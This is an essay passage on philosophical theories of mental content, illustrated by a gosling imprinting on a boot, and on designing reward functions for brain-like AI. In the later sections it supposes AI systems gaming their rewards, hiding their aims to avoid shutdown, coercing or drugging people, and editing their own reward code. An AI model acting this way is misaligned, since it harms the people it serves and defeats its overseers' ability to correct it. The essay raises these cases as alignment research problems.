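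The inborn detector is a harder case for Dretske. In the earlier illustration, 95 per cent of goslings saw only their mother during the sensitive period, so across the species the chance that an active detector had a mother in front of it was about 0.95. Strict indication requires a probability of 1, so the detector never strictly indicated mothers and evolution could not have favoured it for doing so. Dretske could limit the claim to undisturbed nests, but he would need to specify those conditions without simply excluding every case in which the detector was wrong.

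### Millikan: what the user of a state needs

Ruth Millikan's theory doesn't require such reliability, because it starts from the system that uses a state rather than from the state's cause. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) illustrates the idea with vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Monkeys that hear the eagle call look up, which helps them only if there is an eagle. The call therefore means "eagle", even if passing clouds and aeroplanes cause most of the calls. The same reasoning applies when one part of a brain produces a state and another part uses it.

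In general, suppose a system responds to a state R with behaviour B, and the biological purpose of the system is to achieve a result E. Then

*R represents C, where C is the condition that ensures that B achieves E.*

For the gosling, R is the learned state, B is following, and E is staying close to an animal that will protect it. Following has this result when the thing in front of the gosling is its mother, so R represents "mother there". If a gosling has imprinted on a boot, R misrepresents the boot as its mother every time the boot triggers it.

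Such a state can be wrong most of the time, just as a looming detector can be worth having when nearly all of its alarms are false. If attachment to a mother were valuable enough, natural selection would favour imprinting even if four attachments in five were mistakes, because all of the benefit would come from the goslings that followed their mothers. Papineau compares this to sperm, whose function is to fertilise an egg even though nearly all of them die without doing so.

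But natural selection favoured an ability that goslings share, whereas each gosling's learned state is new, because no ancestor followed this particular mother. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) covers such cases by allowing a thing to have a function in either of two ways. The thing may be a copy of earlier things that performed that function, or a device with the function may have produced the thing as a means of performing that function. Millikan calls the second kind of function derived.

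Her standard example is the chameleon, whose skin has the function of matching whatever the animal sits on. This is a relational function, because what it requires depends on something else. On an unusual greenish-brown branch, the skin may turn a colour that no chameleon has ever been. The new colour still has the function of hiding the animal, derived from that of the mechanism that produced it. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, sets out the same structure for the dance with which a bee directs others to nectar. For a gosling whose mother wears leg ring 47, it would look like this:

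| Function of the inherited imprinting mechanism | In this gosling's case | Function of the learned state |
|---|---|---|
| Produce a state that responds to the gosling's mother | Produce a state that responds to goose 47 | – |
| Make the gosling follow its mother | Make it follow goose 47 | Make it follow goose 47 |
| Keep the gosling safe | Keep the gosling safe | Keep the gosling safe |

The learned state gets a function that concerns one particular goose, although no gene specifies her. Millikan calls whatever supplies the details the adaptor, which here is goose 47.

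### When the adaptor is a boot

The gosling that imprinted on a boot complicates this picture. If the inherited mechanism's function is to attach the gosling to the first large moving thing it sees, then the boot is the adaptor, the mechanism has worked, and the learned state is about the boot. If its function is to attach the gosling to its mother, then the mechanism has failed. Millikan's theory supports the second description, because past attachments helped imprinting spread only when they were to mothers.

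In Millikan's theory, a state can have the function of leading the gosling to its mother without having any tendency to do so. Roloff explains that Millikan wants malformed hearts to count as hearts and false beliefs to count as beliefs, so she lets a product keep its derived function even if the process that made it only approximated the normal one. Roloff also distinguishes a broken device from one in the wrong surroundings. A coffee machine with no coffee in it isn't broken, and similarly, the boot gosling's brain has learned exactly as it should, but with a boot where its mother should have been.

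Justin Garson and Papineau use drugs as a test case. Dopamine normally strengthens brain connections after something rewarding happens. Nicotine and amphetamines release dopamine whether or not anything rewarding has happened, so the brain strengthens the connections that lead to taking the drug. Garson and Papineau argue that Millikan's theory cannot give these connections a derived function, because the learning system isn't working normally. They propose instead that a thing can get a function simply because a selection process within one lifetime retained it for what it did. On this view, the strengthened connections would have the function of getting the drug. Roloff replies that the connections still have derived functions, because the way they formed is close enough to normal.

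On Garson and Papineau's broader theory, if the gosling's brain kept certain connections because they led it to the boot, those connections might have a function that concerns the boot. They could also have a derived function that concerns the mother, since Roloff doesn't object to both kinds existing. The learned state might then have two contents, one about the boot, which makes the gosling right, and one about the mother, which makes it wrong.

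Millikan's condition is also vague. She requires that production approximate the normal process "in some undefined degree", and there may be no fact about whether a boot is close enough. If the gosling hatched in an incubator, no goose was ever there to act as the adaptor, so the state can hardly have the function of leading the gosling to one particular goose. It seems to have only the more general function of keeping the gosling near a mother. The state would then be about a mother but not about any particular goose, much as someone can look for a plumber without having a particular one in mind.

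Garson also considers derived functions an inelegant addition to the theory, and Capraru, in *Teleological functional explanations*, argues for adding a condition about how an item contributes to a goal. Roloff answers that derived functions add nothing new. If chameleon skin has the function of matching its background, saying that today's green has the function of matching today's leaf only restates this for a particular case. This seems right, and the main difficulty is deciding which relation the mechanism evolved to produce.

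### The frog's fly

Philosophers usually discuss that difficulty using frogs, which snap at anything small, dark and moving. Fodor asked whether the state that triggers the snap represents flies or small dark moving things. If nearly all such things in the frog's habitat were flies, snapping at small dark moving things was as useful as snapping at flies, so natural selection seems to give no reason to prefer either description.

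The standard reply is that the state is about food, because catching specks of dirt never fed a frog. Yet frogs got food by responding to small dark shapes, so the shapes also help to explain why the ability evolved. In Karen Neander's example, a gene changes an antelope's haemoglobin, which helps the animal absorb oxygen. The antelope can then live higher up, eat better grass, stay healthier and have more offspring. Every step helped the gene to spread, so any of them could count as its function. Similarly, ancestral goslings responded to movement, stayed near a goose, kept warm and survived. The learned state could be about a moving thing, a mother, a source of warmth or something that helps the gosling leave descendants.

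Papineau answers by asking what each part of an animal is specifically responsible for. If the lungs fail, the blood carries too little oxygen, but the heart has still done its job. If a frog catches a fly and can't digest it, the system that aims the tongue has still done its job. That system is for catching insects, so the state that guides it is about insects, not nutrients. (In 2003, Papineau thought the frog's state had no single content.) By the same reasoning, the gosling's following system has done its job once the gosling is beside its mother, even if she is cold or leads it towards a fox. This is a good reason to prefer "mother" to "source of warmth". It helps less in choosing between "mother" and "adult goose that looks after me", since a foster mother would have been just as useful.

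In animals with desires, Papineau gives this role to the desire. The specific job of thirst is to get water into the body, and it has done that job even if the stomach then fails. A belief that guides the search for water is true if acting on it would satisfy the desire. Papineau doubts that frogs have desires, because separate visual channels control how they hunt, avoid obstacles and escape looming threats. The gosling may be a better candidate, because in Byrnes's model reward makes it plan ways to reach the imprinted object, so a single aim can guide many different actions.

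If the gosling wants its mother, reaching the boot doesn't satisfy its desire, even if the gosling settles calmly beside it. Some people will find this hard to accept and say the gosling simply wants the boot. The Stanford entry raises a similar doubt about Papineau's theory, because someone may want sex without wanting the babies that help explain why the desire evolved.

### Neander: what the senses can respond to

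Neander thinks that theories like Millikan's take perception to represent properties it cannot detect. A frog's eyes and visual brain areas cannot respond to nutritional value, so evolution could not have favoured them for doing so. On her theory, the frog's visual state represents something small, dark and moving. This also avoids the absurdly detailed contents that critics have found in Millikan's theory. A frog that eats an infected fly may die, so a benefit-based theory may seem to imply that the state represents uninfected food. Neander's theory does not imply this, because no frog's visual system has ever responded to the absence of an infection.

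Neander's rule, which she developed further in *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), is that a sensory state represents whatever the system has the function of responding to by producing that state. A second condition makes a visual state about the object rather than the light between the object and the eye. The visual system evolved to respond to light as a means of responding to objects, not the other way around.

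On this view, the inborn detector represents a large moving thing, or whatever cue it really uses, so it was correct about the boot. A visual system cannot have evolved to respond to motherhood, because motherhood has no effect on light. It is less clear what the learned state represents, because Neander's theory is mainly about perception. The natural extension of the theory is that the state represents something with the boot's look. That state can still be wrong, for example if a poorly lit bucket triggers it.

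Paul Pietroski made up a species, the kimu, to test intuitions about what innate states represent. The kimu are simple creatures, and animals called snorf hunt them at dawn. A mutation makes some kimu approach red things. These kimu climb hills to see the sunrise and the snorf can't follow, so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's state represents the absence of snorf, since approaching red helped only when it led away from snorf. Pietroski thinks the state obviously represents red. The kimu may never have seen a snorf, and they would walk straight up to a red flag planted among a crowd of them.

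Millikan accepts the result. Papineau suspects that readers of the story picture the kimu as having ordinary colour vision. If the kimu also used the state to find apples or avoid blood, they would need it to track redness, and on his own theory it would represent red. If the state only ever gets them away from snorf, "no snorf here" is a less outlandish description of it. A gosling presumably uses the sight of the boot for more than following, such as to walk round it. It may therefore have one state that represents an object with a certain shape and another that represents the same object as its mother. Neander could then be right about vision and Millikan about following.

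The remaining disagreement is partly about what content should explain. Neander wants it to explain how animals process information, and we need to know the boot's appearance to predict which object the gosling will approach. Papineau wants it to explain when behaviour succeeds, and we have to mention mothers to explain why following kept goslings alive for so long and why this one is in danger.

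### Shea's theory and the verdicts compared

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) combines parts of these theories. It starts with a result that a system achieves reliably in varied circumstances and that helps explain why the system's behaviour has persisted. The behaviour may have persisted through natural selection, through learning from feedback, or because it has kept the individual alive. The content of an internal state then depends on which of its relations to the world helps explain how the system achieved the result. That relation may be a correlation with some condition, or a match in structure like the one between a map and a town.

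For ancestral goslings, the important correlation was between the learned state and the mother. But suppose a farmer always leaves food beside the boot. Following the boot then keeps this gosling alive, and the correlation between its state and the boot helps to explain why. On Shea's theory, the state could come to be about the boot, even if nothing in the gosling's brain had changed.

| Theory | What determines content | What the boot gosling's learned state is about | Is the gosling wrong to follow the boot? |
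|---|---|---|---|
| Simple causal theory | Whatever causes the state | Anything that triggers it | No |
| Dretske | What the state indicated when learning gave it a job | The boot | No |
| Millikan | What the user of the state needed for success in the past | A mother | Yes |
| Papineau | What would achieve the specific aim of the system or desire | A mother, if that is the aim | Yes |
| Neander | What the sensory system has the function of responding to | Something that looks like the boot | No |
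| Shea | The relation that explains how the behaviour succeeds | A mother, or later the boot if it helps the gosling survive | At first |

Some teleosemantic theories imply that the inborn detector is about any large moving thing, but none implies this about the learned state. Which theory is right is still an open question. For example, *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* compares Millikan's answer to the frog problem with a rival answer by Martínez and then proposes a different one.

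### A gosling from the swamp

In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined an exact physical copy of himself forming in a swamp by coincidence. The copy, Swampman, would walk and talk like Davidson but have no evolutionary or personal history. If content depends on functions, and functions depend on history, then nothing in Swampman's head is about anything, which most people find hard to believe.

If the same happened to the boot gosling, its copy would run after the boot just as eagerly, but according to these theories, the copy's state would not be about the boot, a mother or anything else.

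Millikan accepts this. She compares an accidental double to fool's gold, which people may mistake for gold even if they know how to use the word. Her theory is meant to describe what functions really are, as chemistry describes what gold is, so strange imaginary cases don't refute it. In the real world, anything as intricate as a gosling has a history of selection. She would keep her theory even if an accidental double did turn up on some planet, since litmus paper might also turn red in odd circumstances without acid.

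Papineau concedes more. He agrees that an imaginary Swampman is no threat, but says that a real one would show teleosemantics to be false, because selection would no longer be common to all creatures with representations. This seems more reasonable than Millikan's position, though it makes the theory depend on a coincidence never happening. The problem is less serious for Shea's theory, since the copy would start to acquire content once its behaviour had helped keep it alive or it had learned from the results.

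Consciousness makes the objection harder to dismiss. Many philosophers think that two physically identical brains must have the same experiences. If so, it would seem to Swampman that he was seeing something red, and that experience would already be about something. Dretske responded by denying that Swampman would be conscious at all, which few people will find easier to accept than the claim that his states are about nothing.

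### Concepts that evolution never met

According to the Stanford entry, the most serious objection to teleosemantics is that it cannot explain sophisticated concepts. It may explain concepts of things that affected our ancestors' survival, such as food, predators and mothers. Garson gives microwave ovens and celebrities as examples of things that did not affect their survival.

Papineau describes several ways for a new state to get a function. Some thoughts combine older concepts, as in his example "old tables make good toothpicks", which probably nobody had thought before. Learning can also act as a kind of selection, by keeping the states that have useful effects. Finally, parents pass some traits to their young without genes, and Papineau includes the products of imprinting among them. A gosling that grows up with geese acquires a state tuned to geese, as its mother did. If families with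 such states had more surviving young, the states would have a function through natural selection, even though each generation had to learn them again. The boot gosling's state would not get a function this way, because its ancestors had no such state.

Roloff relies on derived functions. The brain may have a mechanism whose function is to form a concept of whatever the person has just encountered and to gather information about it. When someone first hears about democracy, the mechanism produces a concept whose function is to gather information about democracy, even if none of the person's ancestors lived in a democracy. Roloff concludes that the problem of new contents disappears.

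That seems incomplete, because something has to determine what a new concept is about. A pupil who first hears about democracy in a history lesson also encounters voting, ancient Athens and the teacher's opinions, and the concept could be about any of these. The ten pictures of trees raised the same problem. Millikan suggests that inborn learning mechanisms specialise in certain kinds of thing, such as individual faces or animal species, and come with principles for telling one from another. A mechanism for faces can then acquire the purpose of recognising one new face. This is plausible for faces and for animal species such as geese, but it is hard to think of a similar inborn principle for separating democracy from voting. Kim Sterelny, who defends a more limited theory for inborn states, expects "appalling difficulties" in extending it to human beliefs and desires.

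### Content without an address

Turner's argument is about access, meaning whether the genome can specify a circuit that fires when, and only when, a particular learned concept is active. On most of the theories here, a state's content, or what it is about, depends largely on its history, so a state can have either content or access without the other.

The gosling from the swamp has all of the original's connections, and its following circuit responds to the learned state just as reliably, but on the historical theories the state has no content. By contrast, the boot gosling's learned state is about a mother on Millikan's theory, yet nothing in its brain need respond to mothers. If its real mother walked past, the state might not activate. The gosling may not even have a concept of a mother for a gene to locate.

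Even the inborn detector can be about mothers on Millikan's theory, because the imprinting mechanism that uses its output worked well only when a mother was there. A gene can help build a state about mothers in general while specifying only movement and a few hours of learning. Neander would deny that the detector is about mothers, but she and Millikan would agree about which objects make it fire.

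This removes some of the apparent conflict between Turner and people who believe in inborn concepts. Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett argue that people inherit a skeletal concept of a snake. On Millikan's theory, a circuit that responds to long, winding shapes could be about snakes if its users benefited only when snakes were there, but it would still do nothing when its owner read about cobras. So Turner's argument is compatible with inborn states that are about snakes, status or death.

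A theory of content also doesn't explain how an inborn reaction becomes connected to a thought. Papineau mentions social esteem as a possible aim of a motivation. If shame evolved because it protected people's standing, then Marblestone's shame may be about his standing with LeCun, much as the gosling's state is about a mother. Some mechanism would still have to link that shame to a botched explanation of energy-based models.

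## Writing a reward function before an AI has concepts

A programmer who wants an AI to care about something has to decide in advance what the AI's reward should respond to, whereas nobody had to do this for the shame Marblestone describes. The programmer also has to write the code before the AI has learned anything. In Turner's example, the AI should value trees. The obvious plan is to write a reward function that reads the AI's world model and returns the number of trees the AI believes there are.

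Suppose the AI will store its picture of the world as a list **z** of 10,000 numbers. The programmer then needs a rule

*R* = *N*(**z**),

where *N*(**z**) is the number of trees that **z** describes. Before training, nobody can write *N*, because the numbers in **z** don't describe anything yet. Turner is happy to suppose that the AI will eventually form a fairly human-like concept of a tree. But the programmer, like the genome, can't know in advance which of the 10,000 numbers will carry it, or in what pattern.

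The programmer could get around this by adding a camera, training an image classifier on labelled photographs, and rewarding the AI whenever the classifier detects a tree in the camera's images. The classifier would be an innate cue detector, much better than any in the superior colliculus. But the AI would then be rewarded for images of trees, so it could earn reward from a poster of a forest, which is easier to find than a real forest.

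### A planner with a slot for reward code

How much this matters depends on how the AI works. Byrnes has in mind an AI that uses actor-critic, model-based reinforcement learning. It has a learned world model, a planner that uses the model to propose plans, predictors that estimate how rewarding each plan would be, and fixed reward code that corrects the predictors afterwards.

Byrnes explained the human version to the podcaster Liron Shapira in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*. When someone thinks of opening a window, the idea comes from the cortex, and the striatum evaluates it from a lifetime's experience. If the idea seems good, the person gets up. The hypothalamus and brainstem supply the ground truth. Byrnes compares the striatum to a teaching assistant who marks the homework, and the brainstem to a professor who steps in when the assistant misses something serious.

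In an AI, programmers would write the professor's part. Byrnes calls the place for it a "reward function slot" in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, and says programmers can put whatever they want there. Small changes to the reward function can have large effects. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games and gets better at winning when its reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the programmer swaps the two signs, it gets better at losing.

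Developers train today's language models differently. A model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing, so it learns to write what a person might have written. Developers then adjust it with reinforcement learning. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes illustrates how much each stage contributes with rough guesses about a model's chance of producing a difficult proof. The chance is 10⁻⁵⁰ for a random network, 0.1 per cent after learning from text, 1 per cent after training on ratings of its answers, and 30 per cent after training on problems with checkable answers. Counted in factors of ten, learning from text accounts for 47 of the 49.5, or about 95 per cent of the improvement, a little below the 99 per cent Byrnes claims.

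Human writing also contains the word "tree", so a developer can ask a finished model about trees in plain English, but reward code for a newborn brain-like AI can't use the word that way. Byrnes wrote this in June 2025 and added that the balance might change if reinforcement learning took up more of the training. As reinforcement learning's share grows, language-model developers come closer to the position of Turner's programmer.

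### What designers can do that evolution couldn't

| | Evolution | AI designers |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Countless animals over hundreds of millions of years | Many with weak systems, perhaps very few with powerful ones |
| Foresight | None | Can reason about a design before building it |
| Surroundings | Often stable for many generations | Free choice early in training, little control later |
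| Labels for examples | Only from innate cues and bodily signals | From people, for anything people can recognise |
| Order of learning | Depends on growth and hormones | Can test each stage before starting the next |

Evolution selected genes, the genes built drives, and the drives shaped each animal's desires over its lifetime. A programmer writes an AI's drives directly. Byrnes thinks this probably makes the problem easier, though the programmer still has to predict what desires a given drive will produce.

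The number of attempts is harder to compare. According to *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, experts typically write reward functions by trial and error. A reward that exactly matched the task might be 1 for success and 0 otherwise, but success can be too rare to learn from, so experts search for a substitute that gives more frequent feedback. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* applied eight simple sanity checks to the reward functions in published research on self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them.

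Trial and error works as long as the designers can switch off a faulty agent and try again. Byrnes argues that this will eventually fail, because a sufficiently good planner that expects its programmers to switch it off will prepare for that, perhaps by hiding what it is trying to do. Even after thousands of attempts with less capable agents, the designers could get only one attempt with an agent that plans this well.

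An AI's designers have the apparent advantage of choosing its early surroundings. They could make sure that the only large moving thing near an artificial gosling was its mother, or check that an AI recognises hands before teaching it to follow gaze. But Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to keep learning after it leaves those surroundings, as children do when they move to a distant city and drop their parents' habits. He would mostly ignore the "childhood environment" and ask which desires the reward function will produce after years in the real world. He may go too far, since people do keep some early attachments, but continued learning is a good reason not to rely on a well-behaved AI staying that way.

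### Reward code modelled on human drives

Byrnes is trying to find out what reward function evolution gave humans. He thinks the genome produces compassion and respect for norms with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code. Nobody knows what those lines are, and the circuit he proposes for sympathy and approval reward is his guess at a few of them. He wouldn't copy every human drive into an AI, since they also include spite and bloodlust.

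The revised series adds "reward function design" to its list of research programmes, with a priority of four stars out of five, or five for work directly aimed at alignment. Byrnes complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it.

Byrnes wants reward code that people can read. The main alternative is a classifier trained on examples of behaviour that people have rated good or bad. Developers already use such classifiers to train language models. If they train a model too hard against one, it produces outputs that the classifier wrongly rates highly, such as the word "bean" repeated many times. They prevent this by keeping the model close to what it learned from text. A brain-like AI would have no such starting point, and he expects a capable planner to exploit the classifier's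 mistakes with effective plans rather than gibberish.

Readable code can have the same weakness. Code meant to penalise an AI for lying can only penalise lies that somebody detects, so in practice it penalises the AI for getting caught. Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviourist" if it depends on what the AI does and what happens as a result, but not on what the AI is thinking. He argues in *Reward Function Design: a starter pack* (2025) that human social drives are different because they can respond to a thought alone, as when someone feels guilty about a secret.

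To reward an AI for the right thoughts, the code would still have to find them. It would need a predictor that had learned which activity in the world model goes with another person's suffering. Readable code could control how the predictor learns, but the reward function would then depend on a predictor that nobody could read. Programmers would also have to set the strengths of the drives. Byrnes says he wouldn't know where to start without experiments, and that experiments could mislead, because an AI might turn out compassionate towards other AIs and indifferent to people.

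One commenter recommended existing mathematical designs for AIs that accept being shut down. Byrnes replied that such work usually describes the motive an AI should have, but not how to find "human" or "shutdown switch" in a world model learned from scratch. A programmer who could write the motive as exact code could give it directly to the planner and wouldn't need a reward function. He has a similar doubt about inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI works out what people want from how they behave. The AI's designers would first have to identify the people in its unlabelled world model.

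### Cannell's simulated worlds

Cannell would use proxy matching, his explanation of imprinting, to engineer AI. In his 2022 plan, designers raise AIs inside computer simulations and look for designs that produce altruistic AIs. A simple proxy connects the AI's drives to its learned models of other agents, so that it comes to value what those agents want, or their power to get it.

The proxy is much easier to write in a simulation, because the program already stores where every character is and whether it is hurt, and the reward code can look this up. Byrnes objects that the AI must later learn in the real world, where no such records exist. He asked Cannell whether anyone could write the code for the proxy today, then walk around town with it and check its output.

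Cannell suggested two routes. The first is to work out how people detect emotion from faces, gaze and tone of voice, and copy that. The second is to inspect a trained AI, find its models of other people, and use them as the proxy for the next AI. For the first route, he cited reviews of brain-imaging research on emotion, including studies that used films. That research could help explain how people recognise feelings, but a map of brain activity isn't a program that can tell whether a stranger is happy. Byrnes's question is therefore a serious one for the plan, even if the simulations go well.

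### A reward for smiles

Suppose programmers hope to make a household robot want people to be happy. As a first attempt at a proxy for happiness, they use a smile detector, which gives the robot a reward of 1 for every second in which its camera shows a smiling face. The robot's predictor has one context line that is active when the robot thinks someone is pleased and another that is active when it sees a smiling face. As in the spider example, both weights start at zero and the learning rate is 0.5. For simplicity, each event in the table lasts one second.

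| Event | Active concepts | Prediction | Reward | New "pleased" weight | New "smile" weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot brings tea and its owner smiles | pleased, smile | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It passes a toothpaste advert | smile | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Its owner enjoys a book, facing away | pleased | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| It passes the advert again | smile | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
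| Its owner enjoys another chapter | pleased | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.875 |

After the first cup of tea, the robot values pleased people and smiling faces equally. With more experience, it learns the difference and ends up valuing mostly smiles. The learning rule has worked correctly, because it brings the predictions closer to the reward, and the reward was always for smiles.

The robot would collect 30 units of reward an hour by making three cups of tea that each earn a ten-second smile, but 3,600 by standing in front of the advert, so it chooses the advert. The programmers find it there, switch it off and add a line of code that ignores flat pictures. A more capable robot might then try a mannequin, so they require a warm, moving face. Now only living people count, but the robot can make them smile by threatening or drugging them. If it is capable enough to expect the next correction, it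 may keep serving tea until nobody can stop it.

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, have proposed rewards of this general kind. They suggest rewarding an AI for measurable things such as a user's heart rate, steps or exam results, and using the user's feedback to adjust how much each one counts. Silver has added that an AI that understood people's signs of happiness and distress would change its behavior when it started to upset them.

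Byrnes answers Silver and Sutton in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). An AI rewarded for steps could strap the step counter to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for happiness signals could force people to produce them or alter people so that they produce them. Feedback can't fix this if every available combination of measurements has a similar flaw, and the AI could also force people to give good feedback. Silver himself says that making such a system safe needs an enormous amount of research.

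The robot's interest in the advert is an example of specification gaming, in which the reward code rewards something its programmers didn't want. Byrnes distinguishes this from goal misgeneralisation, in which the predictor's estimates differ from the reward code. The robot is in that state after its first cup of tea, when it still cares about people being pleased. If it could foresee what adverts would do to it, it might avoid them, as many people avoid an addictive drug they know they would enjoy. That would be lucky for its owner, but a robot with worse desires could also protect them, for example by editing its reward code before the code could correct them.

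Designers could try to preserve the early state by pausing the predictor's learning in some situations, as Byrnes thinks the human brain does for compassion. If the robot had learned only while a real person was smiling at it, both weights would have stayed at 0.5. It would have kept its concern for pleased people, but also its interest in toothpaste adverts. Byrnes describes a dilemma in which too much learning fits an AI's desires to the flaws in its reward, while too little leaves them dependent on whatever the AI happened to encounter first.

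Animals make similar mistakes, but a gosling that follows a boot hasn't searched the farmyard for the most attractive one. Suppose one plan in a thousand would fool a detector. An animal that tries ten has a chance of about

1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.01

of trying one that does. For a planner that compares 10,000 plans, the chance is above 0.9999, and it will probably choose that plan because the detector rates it so highly. Even a fairly simple program can do this by trial and error. In a boat-racing game, one AI learned to collect points by going round in circles while on fire. People are somewhere between the gosling and the planner. Cannell counts pornography as a failure of proxy matching, and people make it on purpose.

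### Whether human values show that this can work

Turner and Pope see the genome's limitations as a reason for optimism. If the genome can't refer to family or honesty and people still come to care about them, then fairly simple rewards and a lifetime of learning must be enough to produce such values. Designers might be able to instill values in an AI the same way, without locating a concept inside it. Pope wants to know exactly how people develop these values, because the mechanism could be worth copying. In response to the objection that human morality is too unreliable to be a model for a superintelligence, Turner and Pope point out that no bird can lift a ton, but the same aerodynamics applies to aircraft that can.

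Leo Gao, the AI alignment researcher who suggested using a handful of pictures to find a brain's tree concept, thinks such indirect methods may work in humans but fail in much more powerful minds. People use many of their concepts because their brains are limited. For example, they treat a coin toss as a matter of chance because they can't calculate the effects of spin and air currents. A mind that could calculate them would often have no use for the concept of chance. A set of examples that picks out the right concept in a human brain might therefore pick out something very strange in such a mind. But Gao doesn't rule out that capable minds tend to arrive at similar concepts.

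Pope replied that people who learn quantum physics don't lose their morals, and that blind people, who lack visual concepts, care about others as much as anyone does. These are good examples of values surviving a change in concepts, but both involve human brains with human drives, so they are weaker evidence about the kind of mind that worries Gao.

Byrnes agrees with the optimists that human compassion shows some reward function can produce compassion, and he thinks one that would work for a powerful AI probably exists. But sociopaths can be clever and competent without caring about anyone, so he doesn't expect kindness to come with intelligence. He told Shapira that he has no viable plan, and he says nobody else has one either.

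On Byrnes's account, human sympathy starts from cues such as faces, voices and touch, which are hardly more sophisticated than the robot's smile detector. Yet most people would rather have a friend than a photograph of one, and wouldn't drug the friend to get a smile. The way the brain trains its predictors may explain why people don't pursue these proxies more than they do, in which case designers could in principle copy the method. But it may be partly that few people have ever had the power to arrange the world to suit their proxies. Human values would then be much weaker evidence about an AI that has that power.

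## Finding a concept in an AI after training

Turner's programmer could not write the rule *N*(**z**) before training, but can wait until the AI has learned about trees, then pause it, look for the activity that corresponds to trees, and attach the motivation to that activity. Turner's argument doesn't rule out this method, because it concerns only what can be specified before learning. The method isn't available to a genome, since nobody intervenes in a child's brain to connect the concept of death to a fear circuit once the child has learned it.

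Unlike neuroscientists studying a living brain, programmers can also read every number in an artificial network, rerun the network on the same input, and change one number to see what happens.

### How labelled sentences give a direction

When a language model processes a sentence, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple program that reads these activations and estimates whether a certain concept is present. Researchers fit it to examples they have labelled.

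Suppose a tiny model has only three activations, and we want to find its concept of a tree.

| Sentence | About a tree? | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The oak lost a branch | Yes | (2, 3, 1) | 1 |
| A pine fell on the fence | Yes | (4, 1, 1) | 3 |
| The lamp lost its shade | No | (1, 3, 2) | −1 |
| A tile fell on the car | No | (1, 1, 4) | −3 |

The average for the tree sentences is (3, 2, 1), and the average for the others is (1, 2, 3). Subtracting the second from the first gives (2, 0, −2), which points the same way as

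**d** = (1, 0, −1).

This is the direction that stands for trees. The score in the last column is **d** · **z**, which here equals the first activation minus the third. Tree sentences score above 0 and the others below. If "Willows line the canal" produces (3, 5, 1), it scores 2, so the probe classifies it as a tree sentence. The 5 doesn't affect the score because the second activation had the same average in both groups.

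One of Byrnes's predictors would learn in much the same way as a probe. But people supply a probe's labels, so they could train a probe for a concept that has no innate cue, such as sunk costs.

Real models have thousands of activations per layer, yet a probe may not need many examples. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) fitted probes to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model, using 80 labelled sentences for each concept and keeping 20 more for testing. The separate test sentences matter because a probe with thousands of weights could fit 80 examples by luck. The probes distinguished positive from negative sentences with 88.7 per cent accuracy, acceptable from unacceptable conduct with 92.8 per cent, and true from false statements with 94.7 per cent.

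A sparse autoencoder finds directions without any labels. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a long list of directions, called features:

**z** ≈ *a*₁**f**₁ + *a*₂**f**₂ + … + *a*ₘ**f**ₘ

Its training penalises it for using many features at once, so most of the strengths *a* are zero for any one input. A sentence about a wet dog might be represented as 0.9 of one feature plus 0.4 of another. Researchers have to look at what else activates those features before they can guess that one means "dog" and the other "wet". *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) used this method on models that control robots. Some features were associated with successful runs, and others with a type of failure called state hallucination.

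A direction for trees is still not the rule that Turner's programmer wanted. The sentence "The council has felled every tree in the park" would probably score high, although it describes a park with no trees. Rewarding the AI for a high score would encourage it to think about trees, which is different from wanting more of them.

### Byrnes's plan to set a value directly

In 2023, Byrnes proposed a way to connect such a concept to a brain-like AI's plans. He begins with a person who becomes a moon enthusiast as soon as their idol announces that the moon is awesome. On his account, the person's brain now assigns a higher value to the concept of the moon. Moon trading cards now appeal to them, because thinking of the cards involves thinking of the moon, and a supervillain's plan to blow up the moon appals them.

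Programmers could do something similar to an AI. They would let it learn about the world, including language, until it had a concept of human flourishing. Then they would play it videos, mark the moments when someone says "human flourishing" or the video shows a good example, and find the activity in the AI that accompanies those moments. They would then edit the value function, the learned part of the AI that estimates how good a thought is, to give this concept a very high value and perhaps set the value of everything else to zero.

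As a simple model, the value of a thought is a sum over the concepts in it:

*V* = *v*₁*x*₁ + *v*₂*x*₂ + …

Here *x* is how strongly a thought activates a concept, and *v* is the value of that concept. Suppose the programmers set *v* to 10 for human flourishing and 0 for everything else. If the thought of opening a clinic activates "human flourishing" at 0.8, that thought has a value of 8. The thought of charging a battery has a value of 0. But the thought "charge my battery so that I can open the clinic" might activate "human flourishing" at 0.3 and have a value of 3, so the AI would still have a reason to charge its battery.

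Byrnes doubts that a real AI could work out every useful step from its final goal. It would probably have to learn to value things like a charged battery for their own sake, and it might end up caring about them at the expense of flourishing. He hopes the original value would stay larger than these learned ones.

He chose human flourishing partly because examples of it are easy to collect. To find the AI's concept of "I am being sincerely helpful" instead, the programmers would have to identify moments when the AI was being sincerely helpful, but an AI that was only pretending would behave the same way.

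Even for the concept of human flourishing, the activity the programmers found might instead represent someone saying the words "human flourishing", or someone saying them in a video. Byrnes would check by studying when the activity occurs and what it connects to. The programmers would also have to make the edit after the concept had formed but before the AI was willing and able to stop them. Byrnes called the plan mediocre and said he didn't know whether it would lead to a good future.

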